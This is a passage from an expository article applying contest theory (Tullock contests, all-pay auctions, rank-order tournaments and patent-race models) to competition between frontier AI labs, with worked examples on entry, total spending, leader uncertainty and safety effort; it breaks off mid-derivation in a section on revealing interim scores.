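# What contest theory predicts about entry, spending and safety effort in frontier AI races

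## How a race between AI labs can be modelled as a contest

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies rivals who spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize. Economists have used it to analyse lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns, sport and war. More recently, some have applied it to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

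In a contest, rivals cannot recover what they spend, whether they win or lose. Siegel (2008) points out in *All-Pay Contests* that lobbying, research races and competitions for promotion all have this property, because the rivals make irreversible investments before they know the outcome. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, a losing bidder pays nothing. Suppose three labs each spend 30 to win a prize worth 100. The winner ends up 70 ahead and the others are each 30 down. Together they have spent 90% of the prize's value, a share economists call rent dissipation.

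Each rival's choices in a contest depend on what the others do, and the heads of two AI labs have described their own position this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

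### Three forms of contest

A contest success function is the rule that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. Rival i makes an effort x_i, which costs c(x_i), and wins a prize worth v with probability p_i. It chooses x_i to maximize p_i·v − c(x_i). Most of the literature uses one of three contest success functions.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980, to study firms that lobby for government favours. In a Tullock contest,

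p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r).

The exponent r sets the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. At r = 1, effort works like buying raffle tickets, so a lab that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. The same lab wins 80% of the time at r = 2 and 97% at r = 5.

The all-pay auction is the fully decisive case:

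p_i = 1 if x_i is the highest effort, and 0 if any other effort is higher.

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes the all-pay auction as the limit of Tullock's formula as the exponent r grows without bound. In that limit, a lab that puts in one per cent less effort than the leader gets nothing.

In a rank-order tournament, output decides the matter, and output is effort plus luck. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, devised it to explain why a company might triple someone's salary on the day of a promotion. Rival i produces y_i = x_i + ε_i, where ε_i is luck, and the highest output wins by whatever margin. With two rivals,

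p_i = G(x_i − x_j),

where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two rivals' luck.

Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, writes all three rules in one notation, with a luck term that can be included or omitted and an exponent, r, that sets how strongly effort determines who wins. A Tullock contest omits the luck term and has a finite r. Raising r to infinity gives the all-pay auction, and then adding luck gives the tournament. A finite r also reflects luck in derivations of Tullock's formula reviewed by Jia and colleagues, where each rival's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock. On that reading, a low r means a noisy contest.

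Tullock was modelling lobbying, but his formula can also describe research races. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) shows that, under certain conditions, games that economists had developed separately for lobbying and for research races give players the same incentives, so a result for one carries over to the other.

Work on AI also uses a variant called the logit, in which the odds depend on the difference between rivals rather than their ratio. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares labs by the date at which each reaches a fixed level of capability. Every month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. At the value Gan uses for this factor, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals then wins with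 probability 55%, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan chose the value to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of research, and nobody has measured it in the AI market.

### What stands for what in frontier AI

The players are usually the labs. But Google DeepMind draws on the budget of its parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet may be the real player in spending decisions. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to states, such as the United States and China, in which case the prize includes power as well as profit.

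A lab's effort is mostly computing power and skilled staff, and its inputs include chips, electricity and researchers. Jia and colleagues stress that effort in a contest is often produced from many purchased inputs, such as coaching for a sports team. A lab's progress does not rise in proportion to its spending. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so labs differ less in progress than in budget.

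Gan divides all of a lab's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The baseline assumes 50% for capability and 5% for safety. Only the capability share counts as effort in the contest. The safety share is part of what this literature calls safety effort, which is any time, computing power, staff or restraint that a lab uses to reduce harm while giving up some speed or capability.

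In a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, a firm that cuts safety raises its chance of winning and gives its competitors a reason to cut safety too. If the winner's system then causes a disaster, every firm's payoff falls to zero. Gan holds safety effort fixed and studies only speed.

The prize in an AI race is what the winner gains over the losers, which may be much less than the whole value of the industry. Gan gives every lab that survives a basic value B and gives the winner an additional Π. In the baseline, with three labs and Π = 3B, the winner ends with 4B and each of the others with B, so the prize is half the industry's value. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the spread between the winner's and the loser's reward determines how hard the rivals try, while the level of the rewards only affects whether they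 take part. A good reward for the runner-up could therefore bring more labs into AI without making any of them try harder.

Entry cost is what a lab must spend before it has any chance of winning. Tullock's formula leaves it out, because in that formula even the smallest positive effort gives a small chance of winning. A lab with only a few thousand dollars has no chance of training a frontier model, so a contest model of AI has to add a fixed cost for the computing cluster and the team. Labs that have already paid this cost have what Siegel calls a head start, a positive score before the competition begins.

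### Where the fit is loose

A textbook contest has one winner, but several AI labs can sell their models at once. To allow for this, Siegel includes several identical prizes, while Fudenberg and Koh, in their leading example, treat p_i as a share of the prize instead of the probability of winning all of it. The two readings of p_i are equivalent for a lab that cares only about its average payoff. Neither approach helps much in choosing r. If customers can switch easily when a better model appears, arriving first helps a lab but does not determine who leads, so an all-pay auction would overstate the advantage of being first.

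Labs also earn revenue during the race. The lab in second place has customers, and it can serve them with the chips that trained its model, so part of its spending is not lost. Counting its whole data-centre budget as contest effort therefore overstates what it would lose by not winning. Siegel (2010), in *Asymmetric Contests with Conditional Investments*, relaxed the all-pay assumption by studying contests in which all rivals sink part of their investment and only winners pay the rest, but losers still earn no income. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the AI case because firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Gan's model omits revenue during the race.

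Models also differ in how the race ends. A patent race ends when somebody gets the patent. Gan defines the race as running from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the experimental game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward has a one-in-five chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. Fudenberg and Koh set no finish line. Each of their two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good, and they try to explain how far the firms go.

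### Who is ahead, how large the gap is, and luck

*Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) separates contestants' uncertainty about their rivals' characteristics from randomness in performance. For AI races, it is useful to distinguish further between uncertainty about which lab is ahead, how large its lead is, and how much the outcome depends on luck.

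Leader uncertainty means that a lab does not know which lab is ahead, or by how much. It arises because labs wait a while before releasing their best systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and start to earn profits, only after a deployment lag. A lab that studies its rivals' released products therefore learns how capable those rivals were some time ago, not how capable they are now.

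Luck and leader uncertainty can each occur without the other. In Lazear and Rosen's basic tournament, the two rivals are identical and invest the same amount, so neither leads and chance decides the winner. In an all-pay auction where each lab keeps its costs secret, luck plays no part in the outcome, but nobody knows who the strongest rival is.

The distinction matters because luck has its own effect on effort. At Lazear and Rosen's equilibrium,

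c′(x) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, W₁ − W₂ is the difference between the winner's and the loser's rewards. The term g(0) is the density of the luck difference at zero, roughly the chance that the rivals are so close that a little more effort tips the result. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0) and so halves the return to effort. However, a larger standard deviation does not always mean less effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that variance is in general the wrong measure of noise, and that effort falls reliably when luck becomes more spread out in a stricter sense.

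Under Gan's logit rule, the gain from speed depends on the size of the gap between two labs. If the rival's pace is fixed, arriving one month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points when the two are level, 1.5 points when they are a year apart and 0.2 points when they are four years apart. The gain is the same for the lab in front as for the lab behind, so a lab that knows the gap is a year, but not whether it is ahead, has as much to gain from speed as one that knows. More luck weakens the incentive for speed between close rivals and can strengthen it in a lopsided race. Halving the decisiveness of the contest, which makes it noisier, lowers the gain for level labs from 1.9 points to 0.9 but raises the gain for labs four years apart from 0.2 to 0.5. Siegel gives an example with no luck, in which one firm's known head start is so large that it wins for certain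 and nobody invests anything.

Kirkegaard notes that even one hidden characteristic is hard to handle in Tullock contests and rank-order tournaments. Hidden characteristics are easier to handle in an all-pay auction, but that model is deterministic, so the highest bidder always wins. Theorists can therefore study uncertainty about who is ahead most easily in a model that leaves out luck, which is a limitation for AI because an expensive training run can produce disappointing results.

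### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

Uncertainty about the leader's position can affect how many labs enter the race, how much they spend in total, and how much safety effort they give up. These effects need not go in the same direction. For example, a newcomer that cannot tell how far behind it is may enter when it otherwise would not, while the labs already in the race may each spend less or take fewer risks.

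A modeller can change one assumption, such as how decisive the contest is (r) or what the labs know, and derive the effect on entry, spending and safety effort. The algebra does not determine which value of r describes the AI market.

Experiments can check whether people respond to such changes as the models predict. Outside the laboratory, as Sheremeta explains, a researcher sees only performance, which mixes effort, ability and luck, and the competitors have chosen to compete. In the laboratory, the researcher can set the prize and the number of rivals, control for ability, and record effort and safety choices directly. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company advances by 1.0 in a round if it plays Safe and by 1.5 if it plays Unsafe, but its Unsafe choices add to the risk that it loses everything it has earned. The game leaves out the shared danger that worries people most about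 AI, because a company's Unsafe choices put only its own earnings at risk.

Field data from prediction contests, sport and science cover experienced competitors with real stakes, but, as Sheremeta describes, effort is hard to separate from ability and luck in such data. The data are most useful where something outside the rivals' control changed what they knew about each other.

The only evidence about the actual AI race comes from observing the labs, and it is limited because there are few labs and only one history. Outsiders can count entrants, add up announced investment and read safety policies, but they rarely learn where a lab believed it stood in the race when it made a decision. A lab might spend heavily on data centres because the contest is fierce, or simply because it expects many customers.

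## Entry and total spending in theory when the leader is unclear

The simplest case is a Tullock contest with decisiveness r, in which n identical labs compete for a prize worth V and each unit of effort costs one dollar. A lab stops adding money when one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. Identical labs all stop at the same level x, where this condition becomes rV(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each lab therefore spends

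x = rV(n − 1)/n²,

and together they spend rV(n − 1)/n. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two labs spend 25 each, five spend 16 each and ten spend 9 each. Every newcomer makes the others spend less, but the total still rises, from 50 to 80 to 90. (The formula holds while r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that, labs following it would lose money on average.)

### Free entry

With r = 1, each of the n labs expects to win V/n and spends V(n − 1)/n², which leaves it V/n². Suppose that entering costs F. Labs keep joining until the next one could no longer cover F, so V/n² = F and

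n = √(V/F).

The labs then spend V(n − 1)/n in total on competing and nF = V/n on entering, which adds up to V, the whole prize. If V = 100 and F = 4, five labs enter. Each pays 4 to enter and spends 16 competing for a one-in-five chance of winning 100, so each lab breaks even on average.

The number of labs must be a whole number, which usually leaves the entrants a little profit. Cornes and Hartley (2002) calculate the size of this profit in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*. If four labs enter with r = 1, they spend 75% of the prize on competing, and at least 91% once entry costs are included. They also show that when entry costs just under a quarter of the prize, only two labs enter, yet together they spend nearly all of the prize, half of it on entry and half on competing. So a rise in the price of a training cluster would reduce the number of labs without saving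 them money, and a small number of labs does not imply low total spending.

Decisiveness changes the number of entrants much more than it changes the total outlay. The formulas above give these results for V = 100 and F = 4:

| Decisiveness r | Labs that enter | Each spends on competing | All spend on competing | All spend on entry | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 3.6 | 46.2 | 52 | 98.2 |
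| 1 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 27.8 | 83.3 | 12 | 95.3 |

Many labs enter and each competes mildly when luck plays a large part in who wins, but when effort largely decides the winner, a few labs compete so hard that a fourth would not gain by entering.

### When everyone knows who leads

Making one lab stronger has the starkest effect in an all-pay auction, where the lab that exerts the most effort is certain to win. The prize is worth V₁ to the leader and a smaller amount, V₂, to the laggard. This gap can represent a difference in what the labs stand to gain. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that it can also represent a difference in ability, because a lab with half the cost of effort behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much.

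No pair of fixed budgets is stable in this auction. If the leader committed itself to 30, the laggard would spend 31, and the leader would then want to spend 32. Once the bidding passed V₂ the laggard would give up, and the leader would regret having spent so much. Each lab therefore has to keep its rival guessing. In equilibrium the leader picks its spending at random between 0 and V₂, with every amount equally likely, so it spends V₂/2 on average. The laggard spends nothing with probability 1 − V₂/V₁ and otherwise picks from the same range. Expected total spending is

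(V₂/2)(1 + V₂/V₁).

If both labs value the prize at 100, their expected total spending is 100. If the laggard values it at only 50, the total falls to 37.5. The laggard stays out half the time and spends 12.5 on average, while the leader spends only 25 on average because it seldom faces serious opposition. This fall in effort when one rival is clearly ahead is called the discouragement effect. The leader's expected profit is the difference between the two valuations, V₁ − V₂, which is 50 here, and the laggard's is zero.

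A third lab, weaker than both, does not take part. Suppose it values the prize at 40 and considers spending 25. It would beat the leader half the time and the laggard three-quarters of the time, so it would beat both 37.5% of the time. That chance is worth 15, less than the 25 it would spend, and spending any other amount would also lose money on average.

A surprising consequence of the discouragement effect is the exclusion principle. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to shut out the one who values the favour most. With valuations of 100, 50 and 50, total spending is at most 37.5. Without the strongest lobbyist, the remaining two are evenly matched and spend 50 in total. By the same logic, a rule that held back only the leading AI lab could make the others spend more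 than the whole field did before. The argument assumes that everyone knows everyone else's valuation, which *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* states explicitly.

Discouragement is milder in a Tullock contest. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) uses the two-player version to show the origin of the common belief that a gap in ability makes both sides try less. If one lab's effort counts k times as much as the other's and r = 1, each spends kV/(1 + k)². For a prize of 100, each spends 25 when the labs are level, 22.2 when k = 2, 18.75 when k = 3 and 8.3 when k = 10. Both labs always spend something, because a small effort still gives the laggard a small chance of winning.

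A second strong lab removes that chance. Suppose two leaders each spend 25 and their effort counts three times as much as a third lab's. The third lab's first dollar would raise its chance of winning by 1/150, which is worth 67 cents, so it stays out even if entry is free. By Cornes and Hartley's method, a lab known to be weaker than two equal leaders takes part only if its effort counts for more than half as much as theirs. This threshold rises with the number of equal leaders and is 80% against five.

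### When neither lab knows who leads

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $100 with r = 1, and the leader's effort counts three times as much as the laggard's. If the leader spends x and the laggard spends y, the leader wins with probability 3x/(3x + y). Another dollar raises the leader's chance of winning by 3y/(3x + y)² and the laggard's by 3x/(3x + y)². In equilibrium both must equal 1/100, because a hundredth of the prize is worth the dollar spent. The two are equal only if x = y, so each lab spends $18.75. The leader wins three times in four and expects a profit of 75 − 18.75 = $56.25, while the laggard expects 25 − 18.75 = $6.25.

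Now suppose neither lab knows which of them is stronger, and each thinks the odds are even. When both spend the same amount, an extra dollar is worth as much to the leader as to the laggard, so it is worth the same to a lab that doesn't know which it is. Each lab therefore spends 18.75 again. In this contest, uncertainty about the leader does not by itself increase spending.

Uncertainty about who leads changes who enters. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 10. A lab that knows it is behind expects to gain only 6.25 from competing, which is less than the entry cost, so it stays out. The leader enters alone and wins with a token effort, and total outlay is about 10. If neither lab knows who leads, each has an even chance of winning and expects to spend 18.75 on competing, for an expected gain of 50 − 18.75 = 31.25 before the entry cost. Both therefore enter, and total outlay rises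 to 57.5, made up of 20 for entry and 37.5 for competing. Together the labs keep 42.5 of the prize, compared with about 90 when they know who leads.

This can happen even if both labs agree that B is probably the weaker one. Each lab still spends 18.75, whatever the probability, and B's expected profit before entry costs is 6.25 plus 50 times its chance of being ahead. B therefore enters if that chance is more than 7.5%, so it would still join if both labs thought it was 90% likely to be behind.

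Uncertainty about who leads affects entry only when entry costs between 6.25 and 31.25. Below that range, the laggard enters even when it knows its position. Above it, two labs can't both expect to make money even if neither knows which one leads. A larger gap in strength widens the range, so uncertainty adds the most entry when the gap is large. With a gap of ten to one, a known laggard expects to earn less than 1, while a lab that doesn't know its position expects 41.7, because both labs spend so little.

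In this example, the labs spend the same amount on competing with or without uncertainty only because the prize is worth the same to both and the contest works like a lottery. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 100 to one lab and 50 to the other. In the Tullock contest, total spending is 33.3 if they know which is which. If they don't, both act as if the prize were worth the average, 75, and the total rises to 37.5. In an all-pay auction, the total doubles, from 37.5 when the ranking is known to 75 when it is hidden. Spending rises because the lab that values the prize less doesn't know this, so it isn't discouraged from competing. The more decisive the AI race is, the more a hidden ranking should raise spending as well as entry.

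When the leader is unclear, entry in the all-pay auction becomes partly random. Two evenly matched labs would together spend the prize's full value on average, so neither could recover an entry cost if the other were sure to enter. In *Contests with endogenous entry*, Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014) study identical contestants who each enter with some probability and don't see who else has entered. If entry costs 10 and the two labs don't know which of them values the prize at 100, each enters with probability 87%, and expected total spending, including entry costs, is about 74. If they knew, the weaker lab would stay out and the total would be 10.

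Fu and colleagues also found that a larger pool of potential entrants can lower total effort. For example, in an all-pay auction with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 10, two identical candidates each enter with probability 90% and together spend 81 on competing, on average. With three candidates, the probability of entry falls to 68% and total spending on competing to 76. With ten, the probability is 23% and the total is 70. As the pool grows, more of the money goes on entry, and sometimes nobody enters. The number of firms that could afford to build a frontier model would therefore be a poor predictor of how hard the entrants will compete.

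### Labs that know only their own strength

So far, each lab has known either everything about the ranking or nothing. A real lab sees its own unreleased models and has to guess at those of its rivals. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, analyse an all-pay auction of this kind. Each contestant has a cost c for every unit of effort, knows its own c, and knows only the distribution F from which the others' costs come. If the highest possible cost is 1, there are k contestants and the prize is worth 1, a contestant with cost c makes an effort of

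b(c) = (k − 1) ∫ (1/a)·(1 − F(a))^(k−2)·F′(a) da,

where the integral runs from c to 1. The stronger the contestant, the more it does, and only one with the highest possible cost does nothing.

Moldovanu and Sela work through an example with three contestants whose private costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between ½ and 1. For a prize of 100, their formula implies that a lab with the lowest possible cost spends 77, one in the middle of the range spends 23 and one with the highest possible cost spends nothing. Together the three spend 84 on average, and they would spend the same if their costs were public, because a lab with a given cost expects the same profit either way. Secrecy does change who spends the money, because the third lab never competes when costs are public but nearly always does when they are private, since it can't be sure that it is third.

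An entry fee turns this into a large difference in total outlay. Moldovanu and Sela show that a fee keeps out every contestant whose cost is above a cutoff. With a fee of 10, each lab enters if it is in the stronger 68% of the range, so about two of the three enter on average, and total outlay is around 86. If costs were public, the runner-up would expect to gain nothing from competing and could not recover the fee, so only one lab would enter and total outlay would be 10. As in the two-lab example, uncertainty about rivals affects total outlay mainly by keeping labs in the race that would otherwise leave.

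The exclusion principle also fails when abilities are private and contestants look alike beforehand. Moldovanu and Sela note that in such a contest with one prize, a designer who wants effort never gains by limiting the number of contestants. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, reach a stronger result for a designer who can restrict entry to the ablest contestants. Those admitted learn that their rivals must be strong, and every player tries hardest when the designer admits everyone. Whether restraining some labs would increase or reduce effort in the race thus depends on how much the labs know about each other's abilities.

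In these models, whether a winner-takes-all prize maximises total effort depends on how the cost of effort rises. Moldovanu and Sela prove that it does if each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) extends this result to cases with only a few possible levels of ability. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a second prize can increase total effort, because it raises the effort of middling contestants more than it reduces that of the best. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, cost rises with the square of effort, and the split that maximises total effort among three contestants is about 63% for the winner and 37% for the runner-up. Cost rises in the same way in Gan's calibration for AI, where doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power. An AI market in which the second-placed lab earns a good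 income could therefore see more research effort than one in which it earns nothing.

There is no general rule for whether private information raises or lowers effort. In the family of contests that *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines, average effort depends on the mean and variance of the rivals' costs, though for one form of the contest success function the variance has no effect. Epstein, Milchtaich and colleagues, in *Ambiguous Political Power and Contest Efforts*, found a case where private information lowers spending. Two equal lobbyists do not know which of two officials will make the decision. If neither has any useful information, they spend 50% of the prize, the same as if they knew. If each has a separate tip that is right about 85% of the time, they spend only about 40%. The lobbyists are unsure who decides the contest, not who is ahead in it, so the closest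 counterpart in AI would be two labs unsure which line of research leads to the prize. Still, the example shows that shared ignorance and differing private information can affect spending differently.

### An unknown number of rivals

A lab may also not know how many others are in the race, for instance if a government or a well-funded start-up is working in secret. Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, proved that this uncertainty lowers total spending, compared with a contest where the number of players is known and equal to the expected number, provided that at least one player is certain to take part. Kahana and Klunover, in *A note on Poisson contests*, confirmed this when the number of players follows a Poisson distribution and contestants expect at least two players.

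This is because each additional lab raises total spending by less than the one before. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, five labs spend 80 in total. Suppose instead that there are either two labs or eight, with equal probability, so the average number is still five. If the labs knew how many there were, two would spend 50 in total and eight would spend 87.5. If they don't know, total spending averages 68.75, halfway between those figures and well below 80.

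Total spending varies widely around its average. Each lab spends 13.75 in either case, so the total is 27.5 if there turn out to be two labs and 110 if there are eight. With eight, the labs together spend more than the prize is worth, even though none of them made a mistake. Lim and Matros (2009), in *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, found that realized spending can also exceed the prize's value when each potential player takes part with a fixed probability. In their model, total spending always rises with that probability and with the number of potential players. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues, whose contestants become less likely to enter as the pool grows.

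Uncertainty about the number of rivals therefore lowers average spending for a given expected number of labs, while uncertainty about who leads increases the number of labs and, in a decisive contest, how much each one spends.

### Naudé and Dimitri's race to artificial general intelligence

The models above were built for lobbying, sport and procurement. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote one for AI. Two teams compete to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve any kind of problem that a human can. Team i invests x_i and succeeds with probability

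p_i = a_i·x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j).

The number a_i is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b_i measures how hard the research is. Because b_i is positive, a team without rivals still has to invest, and the race can end with no winner. This is more realistic than the Tullock contest, in which a lone team wins by spending almost nothing.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will invest right up to the point where it only breaks even. With a prize of 1 and a cost of c_i per unit invested, that point depends on what they call the competition coefficient,

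ρ_i = a_i/c_i − b_i.

If the coefficients differ, only the team with the highest one invests. For example, suppose the prize is 100, investment is measured in money, and b is 20 for both teams. Team A could succeed with probability at most 0.8 and team B with at most 0.6, so their coefficients are 60 and 40. A invests 60 and succeeds with probability 0.6, so it breaks even. B stays out because, with A investing 60, it would lose money on any investment. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams in an AGI race is unlikely ever to be very large, and in 2018 they estimated that there were about half a dozen serious contenders.

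This conclusion depends heavily on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri themselves show that a leader who maximizes profit invests less and may let the weaker team in. Applying their formulas to the same two teams, and working out the further case in which both maximize profit, gives:

| What the teams maximize | A invests | B invests | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: chance of winning | 60 | 0 | 60% |
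| A: profit; B: chance of winning | 15 | 25 | 45% |
| Both: profit | 19.1 | 9.3 | 43% |

In the middle row, the weaker team outspends the stronger one and is more likely to win. A race between labs that care about profit has more entrants here but less investment, and is less likely to produce AGI. But a single lab willing to give up all its profit to win can keep every other lab out of the race.

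The coefficients are also public in this model. If A and B knew that one of them had the better technology but not which, both would act on the average coefficient, 50. Any division of a total investment of 50 between them would then be an equilibrium. Uncertainty again allows both labs to take part, but this time it lowers total investment from the 60 that a known leader invests alone.

Among other policies, Naudé and Dimitri propose a tax on the winner that depends on how "unfriendly" its AGI is, from nothing for the most desirable system to 100% for the worst. A tax at rate t lowers the coefficient to (1 − t)a_i/c_i − b_i. In the example, a 25% tax cuts A's investment from 60 to 40, and at 75% A gives up. But teams in the model choose only how much to invest and can't make their systems friendlier to reduce the tax, so the tax slows the race without making the resulting AGI safer.

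Naudé and Dimitri's other main proposal is public procurement, in which governments would pay for AGI research and write safety constraints into the contracts. They argue that this could coordinate the search and avoid excess competition, and they cite the European Union's "innovation partnership", a contract under which a public body and selected firms develop something new together. They say that procurement combined with a high tax on unfriendly systems would come close to nationalizing AGI. They do not model the coordination, but they do model a second prize for an advanced but not dominant system, which procurement could supply. The second prize raises every team's coefficient and so increases both investment and the chance that somebody builds an AGI. They accept that this makes public control more urgent. A government that wanted to slow the race would have reason to use the tax without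 the second prize.

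## How news about rivals changes spending during a race

The analysis so far has assumed that each lab sets its spending once. Real labs revise their budgets as rivals release models, publish results or go quiet. Economists began to study such revisions in the early 1980s, in models of firms racing for a patent. These models differ on whether news of a rival's progress raises or lowers spending, and the answer depends largely on whether the trailing lab can still overtake the leader.

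### A small lead that ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a firm with a tiny head start can drive out its rival at once. In the paper's first model, two firms pay a fixed cost for every month of research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research but not both firms'. One firm starts slightly earlier, and both know it.

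If both firms keep going, the leader eventually has enough experience to expect to break even against a rival that never quits. The follower, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss at that point. From then on the leader is certain to stay, so the follower has to leave. Because both firms can foresee this, the follower saves money by leaving at the start, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of success is almost as good as the leader's.

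This argument fails if the follower can overtake. In a second model, research has two stages, and a firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. The follower may therefore stay in the race, sometimes only until a deadline. In a third model, luck plays no part, but each firm sees its rival's work one period late, so a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

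In each period of this third model, a firm can rest, take one step or sprint two steps, and a sprint costs more than twice as much as a step. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. Suppose that the prize is 100, a step costs 5, a sprint costs 20 and the leader is one step from the finish. The equilibrium is then:

| Follower's position | Leader spends on average | Follower spends on average | Chance that the follower quits |
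|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| One step behind | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Two steps behind | 5 | 0 | 100% |

In the middle row, both firms have to be unpredictable. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the sprint. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower 30%.

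Halving the delay in the news halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. As the delay approaches zero, the follower competes only if it is exactly level with the leader. Faster news about rivals therefore lowers total spending in this model. The lag between building an AI system and releasing it is a delay of this kind, and it gives a lab that is slightly behind a reason to continue.

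Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a follower's prospects would not fall as far if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough. Their result also requires a prize too small to support two firms. If two AI labs can both expect to make money even if both stay in the race, a small lead does not force either one out.

### Why level rivals spend the most

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied races in which progress is random and firms adjust their effort along the way. In their main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage patent race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

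A best-of-three race shows why. Suppose the prize is 100 and each stage is a Tullock contest with r = 1. If the labs have won one stage each, the third stage decides the race, and each lab spends 25 and has an expected profit of 25. In the second stage, one lab leads 1–0. The leader gets 100 if it wins the stage and a tied race worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard gets a tied race worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has 25 at stake. With these stakes, the leader spends 14.1 and the laggard spends 4.7. In the first stage, each lab spends 16.4.

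Expected spending over the whole race is 64, compared with 50 if a single stage decided it. The total would be even higher if losing the first stage discouraged the loser less often.

Models with other assumptions predict different patterns. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, cite work by Hörner in which firms invest most when they are far ahead, to secure their lead, or well behind, to stop the rival from extending its lead. Laboratory evidence is also mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) observed the most effort when competitors were tied, less from leaders and the least from followers. An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers's theory.

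### When no lead lasts

In a best-of-three race, a win followed by a loss leaves a lab in the same position as a loss followed by a win. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this property exchangeability in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. It means that an early win keeps its value throughout the race. As one side's wins accumulate, the other gives up, and the paper proves that total spending in such contests stays below a fixed share of the prize, less than 100%, however many stages there are.

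If a lab instead has to win two stages in a row, a laggard that wins the next stage takes the lead. It therefore spends 10.5 on that stage instead of 4.7, and the leader spends 21 instead of 14.1. Expected total spending rises from 64% to 68% of the prize, and Deng and colleagues show that it approaches 100% as the number of consecutive wins required grows.

More generally, they prove that two rivals spend nearly the whole prize if and only if dominance is transient. For example, suppose each lab has at least a 95% chance of reaching, at some point, a position where its remaining prospects are worth at most 5% of the prize. A lab's expected profit at the start then cannot exceed 10% of the prize, because races in which it avoids that position contribute at most 5% and the other races contribute at most another 5%. The two labs together keep at most 20%, so they spend at least 80%.

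Deng and colleagues apply this to markets in which new technology periodically gives a challenger a chance to unseat the incumbent. The incumbent has a large advantage each time, but over enough rounds it almost certainly loses its position. They give Nokia and Kodak as examples of leaders whose strengths lost much of their value when the technology changed. If new methods keep unseating the leading AI lab, two labs could together spend nearly the whole prize, compared with half for two equal labs in a single Tullock contest with r = 1.

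### Telling rivals the score

Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, worked out when telling competitors, such as AI labs, how they stand halfway through a race increases their effort. In the model, two equally able contestants compete over two stages for a prize worth 1, and the higher total score wins. Only the organiser sees the first-stage scores, and it commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal.

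Let x be one contestant's lead after the first stage. The return to a little more effort in the second stage is then g(x), where g is the density of the luck difference, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. With bell-shaped luck, g(x) is highest when the scores are level. Each contestant chooses second-stage effort a so that its marginal cost equals the expected benefit, given what the organiser has revealed:

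c′(a) = E[g(x) | news].

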